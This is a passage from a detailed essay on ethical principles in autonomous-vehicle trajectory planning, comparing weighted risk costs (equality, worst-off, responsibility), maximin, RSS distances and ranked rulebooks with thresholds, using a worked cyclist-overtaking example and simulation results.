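Judged by equality alone, the Wide overtake is better than waiting because its three risks are nearly equal, even though waiting is safer for the passenger, the cyclist and the oncoming driver. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this problem the levelling-down objection. If equality is valued for its own sake, a change can count as an improvement when it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In a starker example from Geisslinger, two people are both certain to suffer a harm of 1.0 under the first option. Under the second, one of them has a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 0.1 and the other is safe. The first option is better under the equality principle because both people face the same risk.

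Defenders of equality usually reply that it is one value among several, and that the others will outweigh it in such cases. Whether they do in the Munich planner depends on the weights. Let w_B be the weight on total risk and w_E the weight on equality, and suppose that the risk to the safest person rises by a small amount δ while everyone else's stays the same. The total-risk cost rises by w_B·δ/n. The gap between the safest person and each of the n − 1 others shrinks by δ. Averaged over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, this lowers the equality cost by 2·w_E·δ/n. Whenever w_E is more than half of w_B, the planner therefore lowers its risk cost by increasing the risk to the safest person, even though nobody benefits.

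Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations, which put the equality weight well above that limit. Suppose two people face risks of 3 and 0 per million on one trajectory and 3 and 3 on another, with the same greatest harm on both. With the weights for total risk and equality both at 1, the first trajectory costs 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 and the second 3 + 0 = 3. The planner prefers the second, unless differences in comfort or mobility outweigh this. The weights in Geisslinger's dissertation are 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off, which avoids the problem because 0.12 is less than half of 0.53. But the method doesn't guarantee this. The weights are averages from an online survey of 247 people, mostly young men, and another group might have given equality more weight.

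Parfit's alternative was to give priority to people who are badly off, regardless of the gap between them and others. A planner could do this by adding up the squares of the risks, so that each further unit of risk counts more for someone who already bears a lot. The scores are then about 0.25 for waiting, 3.9 for the Wide overtake and 9.0 for the Close one. This protects the cyclist as the equality term does, but raising anyone's risk always makes the score worse, so it can never level down. It seems better than the equality term for a planner meant to stop risk from concentrating on one person.

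### Who counts as worst off

Like the worst-case risk measure, the Munich worst-off term can't distinguish between the three trajectories, because the AV could hit the cyclist on any of them. It favors lower speeds, which make a collision milder, but doesn't favor leaving more room.

Ignoring probability also creates a problem of scale. Harms are numbers like 0.5, while risks in ordinary traffic are a few millionths, so without a correction the worst-off term would be far larger than the others. To prevent this, Geisslinger sets the exponent γ by experiment so that the average cost falls in a similar range to the other terms. Reducing a harm of 0.5 to about one in a million would require a γ of about 20. With that exponent, an increase in harm from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the cost 38 times as high, so a slightly harder impact could outweigh a large reduction in the probability of any impact.

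The way the planner measures harm also weakens the case for ignoring probability in the worst-off term. Geisslinger and colleagues introduce the term because a likely bruise and an unlikely death can carry the same risk, and the other terms treat them alike. But their harm value is itself the probability of a serious or fatal injury if the collision happens. The worst-off term therefore leaves out the probability of the collision but includes the probability of the injury, and it cannot identify the trajectory that might kill someone.

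In 2017, Derek Leben proposed a different Rawlsian rule, known as maximin. The car estimates each affected person's chance of survival under each available action, then chooses the action that gives the person least likely to survive the best chance. Leben argues that people would agree to this rule if they did not know which of the affected parties they would be. He also defends maximin more generally as the best solution to the problem of getting self-interested people to cooperate. Because survival chances take into account the probability of a collision, his rule resembles the criterion in the table's row for highest individual risk. It would have the AV wait, and it would prefer the Wide overtake to the Close one.

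Geoff Keeling objected in 2018 that Leben misreads Rawls and that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of whoever is worst off. An extreme case illustrates the second objection. Suppose that one action leaves one person with a 1 per cent chance of survival and 19 others safe, while another leaves all 20 with a 2 per cent chance. Maximin requires the second action because it raises the worst-off person's chance by one percentage point, even though it would almost certainly kill most of the 20. It is hard to believe that people who did not know which of the 20 they would be would agree to that. If they were equally likely to be any of them, their chance of survival would be about 95 per cent under the first action and 2 per cent under the second.

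Rawls's purpose also differed from a planner's. He used maximin to choose the basic institutions of a society, and his argument relied on people having no basis for estimating the probability of ending up in any position. An AV has estimates of the probabilities, even if they are poor. Leben's rule is more plausible when the numbers of people are similar and their risks differ greatly, as in the overtaking example, where it protects the cyclist and raises total risk only slightly.

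### Why responsibility reduces a person's weight

The remaining term makes the risk to someone count for less if that person is responsible for the danger. Let rᵢ be person i's share of responsibility, from 0 up to but not including 1:

J_R = r₁·R₁ + r₂·R₂ + … + rₙ·Rₙ

J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B/n)·J_R

The planner subtracts J_R because responsibility is meant to reduce a cost already included in J_B. The responsibility term changes the factor on each person's risk in the total-risk part from w_B/n to w_B·(1 − rᵢ)/n, so a responsibility of 0.5 halves the weight of that person's risk.

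Geisslinger warns that a negative term is dangerous because, if it could exceed the positive ones, the AV would deliberately try to raise the risk to the responsible person, which would amount to punishment. Two restrictions are meant to prevent this. The term has the same weight as total risk and is divided by the same n, and r stays below 1, so the factor never falls to zero. Geisslinger and colleagues left the division by n out of the formula in a 2022 preprint of their paper. With three people, J_B counts each person's risk at one third, so subtracting r times the full risk would make the factor negative for any r above one third.

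Even in the corrected formula, the restrictions cover only the total-risk term. If the responsible person is also the safest person in the scene, the equality term still favours raising their risk. With the dissertation's weights, doing so lowers the planner's risk cost once r exceeds about 0.55.

Responsibility can also change which overtake the planner chooses. With the dissertation's weights and nobody responsible, the cost is 0.62 for the Wide overtake and 0.78 for the Close one, leaving out the worst-off term, which is the same for both. If the cyclist has broken a rule and r is 0.5, the costs fall to 0.53 and 0.52, so the planner chooses the Close overtake instead.

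To decide who has broken a rule, the planner calculates a reachable set for each road user, the area that person can physically and legally reach by a given moment. If a possible collision lies inside the cyclist's reachable set, the cyclist is not responsible for it. If the collision lies outside the set but is physically possible, the cyclist could reach that point only by breaking a rule and so counts as responsible. Reachable sets also help with cases such as rear-end collisions, where the vehicle behind had more room to avoid the crash. It is an open question how large r should be. Geisslinger says only that running a red light should presumably count for more than failing to indicate.

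Geisslinger and colleagues defend the principle on grounds of fairness to people who follow the rules and of deterrence, since pedestrians might learn to step in front of AVs because the vehicles always stop. The deterrence argument is weak because a pedestrian would have to know about a change in risk of perhaps one in a million, and care about it more than about being hit by a car. The fairness argument is better, but it requires information that the planner lacks. Antti Kauppinen points out that moral responsibility is complicated, and Geisslinger and colleagues concede this with the example of a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape a pursuer. The planner cannot distinguish that person from a careless one. It cannot distinguish a child from a careless adult either, because it deliberately ignores age. Geisslinger and colleagues reply that no system will be perfect and that engineers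 should start anyway. That is a good reason to tolerate errors in a useful term, but leaving r at zero for pedestrians would avoid this error.

### Who should bear the risk of driving

People in heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road even when they drive perfectly, so the planner assigns everyone in a motor vehicle a small responsibility based on the vehicle's mass, even if they break no rules. Geisslinger and colleagues compare this to strict liability, under which people must pay for damage they cause even if they were not at fault.

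Kauppinen goes much further, arguing that someone can become liable to bear a risk by voluntarily doing something that foreseeably creates it when reasonable alternatives exist. Choosing to ride in an AV will usually meet that description, so he concludes that AVs should, other things being equal, shift risk from bystanders to their users. He adds that if vehicles cannot take account of everything that affects liability, this is a reason against introducing them or for restricting their use.

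In the overtaking example, Kauppinen's argument supports the Wide overtake over the Close one. If the passenger's risk counts for half, the total falls from 3.42 to 2.81 for the Wide overtake but only from 3.06 to 3.03 for the Close one. The passenger is also the only person who gains from overtaking, which strengthens the case for giving the passenger more of the risk. But the Wide overtake also imposes a risk of 1.2 per million on the oncoming driver, who gains nothing from it. On Kauppinen's view, the oncoming driver may also be somewhat liable for choosing to drive, but not for the AV's decision to pull out. Benefit and liability therefore support waiting much more clearly than they support either overtake.

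The argument from voluntary choice is weakest for passengers who have no good alternative, such as a blind person in a town without buses. It also depends on what the AV replaces, because someone who gives up driving for a safer AV lowers the risk to bystanders. A rule that makes the AV more dangerous for its passengers could discourage people from switching. This worry motivated the surveys in which people approved of self-sacrificing AVs but preferred to ride in other AVs.

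Brian Berkey makes the more modest argument that manufacturers should distribute risk fairly as well as reduce deaths and injuries overall. Fairness rules out programming AVs to systematically favor their own occupants over people in other vehicles, including human-driven ones, but it doesn't require the occupants to accept more risk than anyone else.

Katherine Evans and colleagues proposed a more flexible scheme, ethical valence theory, in 2020. Each road user has a claim on how the vehicle behaves, and the claim's strength is its valence. The vehicle weighs the harm each action might do, and the uncertainty about that harm, against the strength of the claims. Evans and colleagues want a method that can express several moral positions and help test whether the public would accept the results, rather than one that settles what morality requires. One position might favour the pedestrian over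 the passenger up to some level of danger to the passenger, while another might do the reverse.

If valence simply multiplied a person's risk, it would be mathematically very close to responsibility. Weighting the cyclist's risk about 18 per cent more, or the risk to both car occupants about 15 per cent less, makes the Wide overtake better than the Close one on total risk. The choice of description still affects how people argue about the numbers. A responsibility value leads people to ask what someone did to create the danger. A valence can also depend on who someone is, which makes it easier to protect children but also to discriminate.

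### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of test problems for planning software. The scenarios cover cities, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. Some come from recorded traffic, and others are hand-made to be dangerous. The *ethical* planner gave equal weight to total risk, equality and the worst-off. The *selfish* planner minimised only the AV's own risk, and the *standard* planner ignored risk.

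Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. These were lower for every group under both planners that considered risk than under the standard one. The ethical planner kept the AV's risks about as low as the selfish planner did, and risks to people outside the AV, especially vulnerable road users, were significantly lower than under the selfish planner. Vulnerable road users still faced higher risks than others because collisions hurt them more. The harm from the crashes that occurred mostly followed the same pattern, but harm to people outside the AV as a whole was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

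Geisslinger later repeated the test with the survey weights and also ran each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all crashes in the 2,000 scenarios, with the harm to each injured person scored from 0 to 1. The figures for people outside the AV include vulnerable road users.

| Planner | AV | All people outside the AV | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
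| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard, ignoring risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The ethical planner did less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish one. But it reduced total harm by only 2 per cent, so it mainly shifted harm between groups. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by 1.91, while harm to the AV's side rose by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles by 1.07. Someone who thinks motorists should bear more of the danger they create will welcome that shift. Most of the reduction in harm came from considering risk at all, which the selfish planner also did.

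The results for single principles are less favourable to the combination. A planner that only minimised total risk did almost exactly as well as the ethical planner, causing slightly less harm overall and slightly more to vulnerable road users. The planner that used only equality protected vulnerable road users best, but it caused over 5 units more harm to the AV than the total-risk planner and hardly changed the total harm to people outside the AV, which is close to levelling down. The planner that used only the worst-off principle, which ignores the probability of a collision, caused more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as the total-risk planner, and nearly as much harm overall as a planner that ignored risk.

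These figures cannot be carried over to real traffic. The difference of 1.91 for vulnerable road users is about two expected serious injuries, which a handful of crashes could produce. Geisslinger warns that the hand-made scenarios are much more dangerous than ordinary roads. In a 2023 competition on such scenarios, the winning planners solved between 36 and 50 per cent of them. The simulated road users also follow fixed paths and never react, so a car may slowly run into the back of a stopped AV. Because the AV has to avoid every collision by itself, neither test included the responsibility principle, and its effects are unknown even in simulation. When the paper appeared, the researchers' university, TUM, announced plans to road-test the software in its research vehicle, EDGAR.

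One observation from the dissertation may carry over more easily. The difference in how the selfish and ethical planners drove was hardly visible in any single scenario, but over 2,000 scenarios they distributed harm differently. So a passenger or police officer watching one AV could not tell which planner it used.

### Whether rival principles belong in one sum

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner in the journal that had published it. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the comment argues that Geisslinger and colleagues took some ethical principles out of context, and that these principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The first criticism fits the worst-off term well, because that term turns Rawls's argument about a society's institutions into a rule about the hardest possible impact.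 The overtaking example confirms the second, because minimising total risk leads to a different overtake than equalising risk does.

Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides of an older dispute in medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles to guide doctors: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser replied that such a list borrows from theories that contradict each other and gives no guidance when its principles conflict. A weighted sum always produces an answer, even when principles conflict, but the answer depends on weights that none of the theories supplies. A strict utilitarian would give equality zero weight, and a follower of Leben would give total risk zero weight.

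Geisslinger argues that the conflicts between the principles are a reason to combine them, because each one alone leads to choices that most people would reject. He illustrates the problem with using total risk alone by comparing two options. In the first, one person faces a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 1.0 while another is safe. In the second, both face a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6. Minimising total risk would mean choosing the first option, at 0.5 against 0.6, although many people would find the second fairer. The survey offers some support for combining the principles. Some set of weights could reproduce the answers that four fifths of the participants gave to its nine questions, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers.

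That is evidence that a weighted sum can describe how people choose between simple options with two people and stated risks. It does not show that the average of their weights is right, or that anyone would accept it in traffic. With any positive weights, a large enough gain on one term also outweighs a given loss on another, so no choice of positive weights can represent the belief that a cyclist's safety should never give way to a passenger's comfort.

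## Ranking values by priority and setting limits

A designer who never wants to trade a cyclist's safety for a passenger's comfort can make the cyclist's safety a constraint instead of a cost. The planner rejects any trajectory that violates a constraint, while a cost only makes a trajectory rank lower. In 2017 Sarah Thornton and colleagues compared constraints to moral duties, which rule out certain acts whatever good they would do, and costs to consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. For example, an engineer could make avoiding pedestrians a constraint and keeping to the lane a cost, so that the AV may cross a lane line to get round someone.

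Constraints fail when no trajectory can meet them. In the overtaking example, even waiting puts the cyclist at a risk of 0.5 per million, so a constraint of zero risk would exclude all three trajectories. The designer then has to accept some risk, penalize violations (which again requires weights), or rank the constraints so that the AV breaks the least important ones first.

### Limits based on fault

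Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, sets limits according to who would be to blame for a crash. Its best-known limit is the distance an AV must keep from the car in front:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r is the AV's speed and v_f the speed of the car in front, which may brake as hard as b_max. The AV takes ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms add up to the distance the AV covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

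Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then about 23 metres. If the company assumes that its AV will brake at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to about 14 metres. Whoever sets these parameters decides how much danger an AV may create without incurring blame, even though the formula looks like pure physics.

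RSS has similar limits for sideways distance, along with rules for right of way and for places where a parked car might hide a pedestrian. If everybody followed them and the assumptions held, there would be no crashes. But a gust of wind can push a cyclist further sideways than the model assumes, and a car that hits a fallen tree stops faster than any brakes could stop it. Nobody is at fault in such cases, and RSS does not specify who should bear the risk. In the overtaking example, both overtakes could respect every RSS distance if the assumed swerve is small enough. RSS would then provide no basis for choosing the overtake that puts the cyclist at a risk of 1.0 per million over the one with a risk of 3.0.

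### How a rulebook compares trajectories

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a more general method, which they used on the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules. Each rule is a function that assigns every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome fully complies and higher for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of the AV and everyone else in the scene.

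How a rule measures violations matters because the AV will sometimes have to break it. If a 45 km/h speed limit scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any speeding, an AV that has to speed up to escape a hazard can't improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that an AV that can't avoid a crash still brakes. Because no outcome counts as infeasible, the planner can always pick the least bad one.

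Two rules can stand in one of three relations:

- Strict priority: one rule ranks above the other, as avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly.
- Equal rank: the two rules matter equally.
- No ranking: the rulebook leaves open which matters more. Wongpiromsarn gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example.

The rankings must be transitive, so if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. The test for comparing two outcomes x and y is then:

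x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

x may be worse than y on a rule only if x is better on a more important rule. If x meets this condition against y but y does not meet it against x, then x is strictly better.

The risks in the overtaking example can serve as violation measures. Suppose one rule measures the cyclist's risk and another measures the combined risk to the passenger and the oncoming driver. That combined risk is 0.01 per million for waiting, 2.42 for the Wide overtake and 0.06 for the Close one. If the cyclist's risk ranks higher, the Wide overtake is better than the Close one because it lowers the cyclist's risk from 3.0 to 1.0, even though it is worse for the occupants. If the occupants' risk ranks higher, the Close overtake is better. If the two rules are not ranked against each other, neither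 overtake is better, and they are not equally good either.

Strict rankings and weighted sums are both special cases. When every rule has its own place in a single line, the test gives a lexicographic order, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. When two rules have equal rank, x is at least as good as y only if it is no worse on either rule, so a gain on one cannot make up for a loss on the other. Designers may allow such trades by merging the two rules into one, a·r₁ + b·r₂, with any positive a and b. A planner that merges all its rules this way is an ordinary weighted planner.

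Ranking the two rules equally therefore gives the same result as leaving them unranked when a rulebook contains no other rules. But designers can set an exchange rate between rules of equal rank, while with unranked rules they can still decide whether one should come first.

Censi and colleagues see this openness as a strength, because a regulator can fix the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. They tested a rulebook in a scenario where a parked vehicle blocked part of the lane. Keeping clear of obstacles and staying in lane both ranked below getting past the vehicle and above taking a short path, but they were not ranked against each other. The AV could squeeze past inside its lane or cross the line to leave more room, and the rulebook ranked neither option above the other. The AV crossed the line when the researchers ranked clearance higher and squeezed past when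 they ranked lane keeping higher.

The vehicle must still act when two risks are unranked, so developers add priorities until the planner has a complete order. If a regulator leaves two people's risks unranked, the manufacturer therefore decides between them. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability, which should be set by national or global rules after public debate. In 2019 nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that fully covering the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ordered groups, and they considered every priority below human safety open to discussion.

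In one of their tests, such a priority changed which vehicle the AV hit. They gave the planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the AV, which was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the AV had to hit one of them. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and the impact was gentler. When avoiding collisions that were the AV's fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

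The second choice is defensible because the driver in the other lane has done nothing wrong. But the AV then avoids blame by having a harder crash, which also endangers its own passenger. Censi and colleagues say that ranking at-fault collisions first fully captures the concept of RSS. This ranking captures the priority RSS gives to avoiding blame, but the planner still needs something like the RSS distances to determine who is at fault.

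### A published ranking and the planner beside it

In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) scored simulated driving with a detailed catalogue of 25 rules from July 2026. The catalogue ranks the rules by level, and level 10 is the most important. Most of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

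| Level | Examples of rules |
|---|---|
| 10 | Avoid collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, leave cyclists room when passing, keep out of bike lanes |
| 9 | Avoid collisions with vehicles, stay off surfaces the AV cannot drive on |
| 8 | Obey stop signs, yield at crosswalks |
| 7 | Stay on the drivable surface, obey traffic lights |
| 6 | Avoid driving alongside another vehicle at a similar high speed |
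| 3 | Keep the speed limit, following distance and side clearance |
| 2 | Follow the route, keep moving |
| 1 | Yield to traffic with priority, limit jerky driving |
| 0 | Comfort, closeness to the recorded human path |

The catalogue gives cyclists considerable protection. The required passing distance grows with the AV's speed and reaches about 2.7 metres at 50 km/h, so a pass that leaves 1.1 metres would break a rule at the highest level. The ranking of some other rules is easier to dispute. The rule on yielding to traffic with priority is at level 1, the same level as smooth acceleration and two levels below the speed limit, although failing to yield can cause a serious crash.

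However, the planner that Hajieghrary and colleagues built does not follow this ranking. It groups nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, traffic rules, comfort and efficiency. Collisions with cyclists and collisions with cars fall into the same tier, so only the scoring puts level 10 above level 9. Twelve of the 25 rules, including those on stop signs and crosswalks, have no term of their own in the planner.

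The tiers are soft constraints, which the planner may violate. The size of a violation is called slack. The penalty is the square of the slack multiplied by a weight, which is 100 million for safety, 100,000 for traffic rules, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints.

To save computing time, all the rules in a tier share one slack value at each moment, which has to cover the largest violation. As a result, once the planner incurs a penalty for coming too close to a car, it can come equally close to a cyclist at the same moment with no further penalty. Adding up violations would at least penalize the planner for each person endangered.

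### Risk measures and thresholds for each rule

The original rulebook compares outcomes after the fact, but a planner has to choose before it knows whether the cyclist will swerve. Wongpiromsarn, one of the creators of rulebooks, extended them to this situation in March 2026. Each rule r gets its own risk measure ρ, such as the average, the worst case or CVaR, and its own threshold γ. The planner then applies the rulebook test to the amount by which the risk of a trajectory τ exceeds the threshold:

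r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(r, τ) − γ, 0)

All trajectories at or below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, which lets lower-ranked rules decide between them.

Wongpiromsarn proves that this method never produces cyclic preferences, in which a planner prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A similar and natural rule does produce them. Suppose a planner ignores any difference in the cyclist's risk below 0.5 per million and then picks the shorter delay. Trajectory A has a risk of 1.0 per million and a delay of 20 seconds, B has 1.4 and 10 seconds, and C has 1.8 and no delay. The planner prefers B to A and C to B for their shorter delays, because each pair's risks differ by only 0.4. But it prefers A to C, because A's risk is lower by 0.8. A fixed threshold avoids the problem by giving each trajectory a single score on each rule, whatever the alternatives are.

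A second result is that any trajectory with a lower excess risk on some rule than the one the planner selects must do worse, in at least some possible circumstances, on another rule that does not rank lower. A weighted planner offers part of this guarantee, since any alternative that improved one term without worsening another would have had a lower weighted total. Ranking the rules also ensures that the planner never rejects a gain on a higher-ranked rule solely because of a loss on a lower-ranked one.

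In Wongpiromsarn's driving example, an AV travels at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Someone has a 0.1 per cent chance of stepping into the road whatever the AV does. There is a further 0.9 per cent chance that someone will step out if the AV slows at all, taking this as an invitation to cross, and another 1 per cent chance that someone will do so only if it brakes hard. The AV can keep its speed, slow gently, brake to a stop, or keep its speed and move one metre out of its lane. Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second, followed by traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other. The square of the impact speed measures how bad a collision is.

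| Trajectory | Average collision score | Worst case | Other rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.225 | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1.75 | 175 | Traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently makes the worst crash milder but raises the average score nearly eightfold, because more people then step into the road. Each of the four trajectories is best under some setting. If the designer accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of collision, the AV keeps its speed. If not, it brakes to a stop, or moves over if it is allowed to go a metre outside the lane. It slows gently if the designer uses the worst case as the measure, sets the collision threshold between 175 and 225, and applies a strict lane rule.

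The example has two weaknesses as a guide to real traffic. Its 0.1 per cent chance of collision is 1,000 per million, far higher than any in the overtaking example. It also has no oncoming traffic, so moving over endangers nobody. Wongpiromsarn took the idea from an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. If the example included that car, a lane-keeping rule would be a poor substitute for a rule about the risk to its driver.

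### Thresholds in the overtaking example

Suppose a designer ranks the cyclist's risk first, the occupants' combined risk second and progress third, and measures risk by averages. If both thresholds are zero, the AV always waits, because waiting gives the cyclist the lowest risk. The other two rules never affect the decision, so the AV would wait even if the delay were 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds.

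The table shows what happens with thresholds of 1.0 per million for the cyclist and 2.5 for the occupants.

| Trajectory | Cyclist's risk | Excess over 1.0 | Occupants' risk | Excess over 2.5 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 20 s |
| Wide overtake | 1.0 | 0 | 2.42 | 0 | 0 s |
| Close overtake | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 s |

Waiting and the Wide overtake both meet the thresholds, so the AV chooses between them on progress and takes the Wide overtake. The cyclist still comes first in the unchanged ranking, but the AV now doubles the cyclist's risk and raises the occupants' by 2.41 per million to save 20 seconds. This trade results from the thresholds, even though nobody wrote down an exchange rate between risk and time.

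Small changes to the thresholds reverse the AV's decision. If the occupants' threshold is 2.4 instead of 2.5, the Wide overtake exceeds it by 0.02 and the AV waits. Estimated risks are much less precise than that, because they depend heavily on the predicted spread of a cyclist's position. Noise in its predictions could therefore change the behaviour of an AV close to a threshold.

The result also depends on how the designer groups people. The combined limit of 2.5 treats the passenger and the oncoming driver as one party, although only the passenger gains from the overtake. A separate limit of 1.0 for the oncoming driver would exclude the Wide overtake, which exposes that driver to a risk of 1.2.

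Thresholds also discard information about safety. If the cyclist's threshold rises to 3.0, both overtakes pass every test and cause no delay, so the planner ranks them equally even though one is three times safer for the cyclist. A designer can fix this by adding the cyclist's risk again at the bottom of the ranking, with a threshold of zero, so that it breaks ties but never overrides progress.

### A trace of a higher value

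The usual objection to strict rankings is that they require sacrificing any amount of a lower value for even the smallest gain in a higher one. An AV that ranks cyclists strictly first would accept a hundredfold increase in its passenger's risk to reduce a cyclist's by a billionth, which hardly anyone who says that cyclists should come first would want.

Thresholds resolve the objection for ordinary traffic, where good options usually fall below them, but not when every option is above the threshold. This can happen in emergencies, when a bad choice does the most harm. Suppose a cyclist has fallen in front of the AV. Braking in its lane gives the cyclist a risk of 10,000 per million and the occupants a risk of 1 per million, while swerving gives the cyclist 9,999 and the occupants 5,000. With the thresholds from the overtaking example, the AV swerves, multiplying the occupants' risk by 5,000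 to reduce the cyclist's by a hundredth of a per cent.

A designer could alternate between the two groups and lower the thresholds in steps. The first rule might be to keep a cyclist's risk below 20,000 per million, and the second to keep the occupants' risk below 1,000 per million, with later rules lowering each threshold. The AV would then brake in its lane, because both options satisfy the first rule and only swerving breaks the second. But each added step requires another judgement about how much risk to one group is acceptable to reduce risk to the other, so with enough steps the ranking becomes a table of exchange rates between the two groups' risks.

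This weakens the case for using rankings instead of weighing, but rankings are still useful. A threshold is easier for the public to debate than a weight, since people can discuss whether one in a million is an acceptable risk to a cyclist without knowing the other terms in a formula. A ranking also guarantees that the system never accepts a risk above the limit for the sake of comfort when a trajectory below the limit is available. A weighted sum guarantees this only if its weights are large enough.

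### When weights can reproduce a ranking

The weights needed to reproduce a strict ranking depend on the options. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference between any two trajectories on the higher-ranked rule, and M the largest difference on the lower-ranked rule. The weighted sum gives the same order as a strict ranking if the higher rule's weight is more than M/δ times the lower rule's. In the overtaking example, weighting the cyclist's risk 1.2 times as heavily as the occupants' is enough, provided that the penalty for a second of delay is less than about 0.15. The planner then ranks waiting first, the Wide overtake second and the Close overtake third, as the strict ranking with zero thresholds does.

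These weights work only for those three trajectories. If a fourth trajectory lowered the cyclist's risk by 0.01 and raised the occupants' by 2, the weight would have to exceed 200. A planner that can vary its path continuously will find ever smaller differences in risk, and there may be no single weight large enough for all of them.

The shape of the penalty also matters. Suppose violating a rule by an amount s improves comfort by b·s. With a linear penalty w·s, every violation is a net loss once w is greater than b, so a finite weight is enough to prevent violations. With a squared penalty w·s², the optimal violation is b/(2w), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero.

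Hajieghrary and colleagues chose squared penalties because their solver handled them more reliably, and they state that their planner does not guarantee the priority of higher tiers. The missing guarantee matters little for large violations. Coming 17 centimetres inside the 3-metre safety buffer adds the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by about 114 km/h, so the planner will hardly ever go that far into the buffer to avoid speeding. Coming one millimetre inside adds the same penalty as exceeding the limit by 0.7 km/h. The weights thus keep safety ranked above speed wherever the difference would matter.

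The buffer itself is a bigger concern, because changing a rule's weight cannot correct how the rule measures distance. The planner measures the buffer between the centres of the two road users, and most cars are longer than 3 metres, so two cars could touch nose to tail without violating it. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that this collision model does not fully cover long vehicles.

They also suggest how a future version with linear penalties could check its weights. Each time the solver finds a trajectory, it also calculates multipliers, which show how much the rest of the objective would fall if a constraint were slightly looser. If the weight on a constraint exceeds its multiplier, violating it does not lower the total objective, and the weighted solution matches the strict ranking in that situation. The check would certify the weights for one traffic situation at a time, and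 only for the solution found and others close to it, because driving problems often have several separate solutions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

### Computing time and test results

Solving a strict ranking exactly usually means optimising the most important rule, fixing the result and moving on to the next. This requires several optimisations in every planning cycle, so Hajieghrary and colleagues combined all their tiers into a single optimisation. On a workstation, their planner took a median of 28 milliseconds per decision, against a target of 100. The hardest cases took up to 5.7 seconds. With the solver limited to 90 milliseconds, the longest decision took 104 milliseconds, but the planner had to use an unfinished solution in about 12 per cent of cases.

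They tested the planner on 150 simulated scenarios from Waymo's recorded traffic, in which other vehicles reacted to the AV. The planner's compliance with 16 rules about safety and traffic law averaged 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for a replay of the recorded human driver and 91.8 and 91.5 per cent for two simpler planners. Compliance is the share of all moments without a violation, including those when a rule did not apply, so these figures are a weak measure of absolute safety.

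The benefit came from ranking the tiers by weight, not from the size of the weights. When the researchers gave all four tiers the same moderate weight, the gap to the human driver grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points, and when they gave all four the highest weight, it grew to 1.03.

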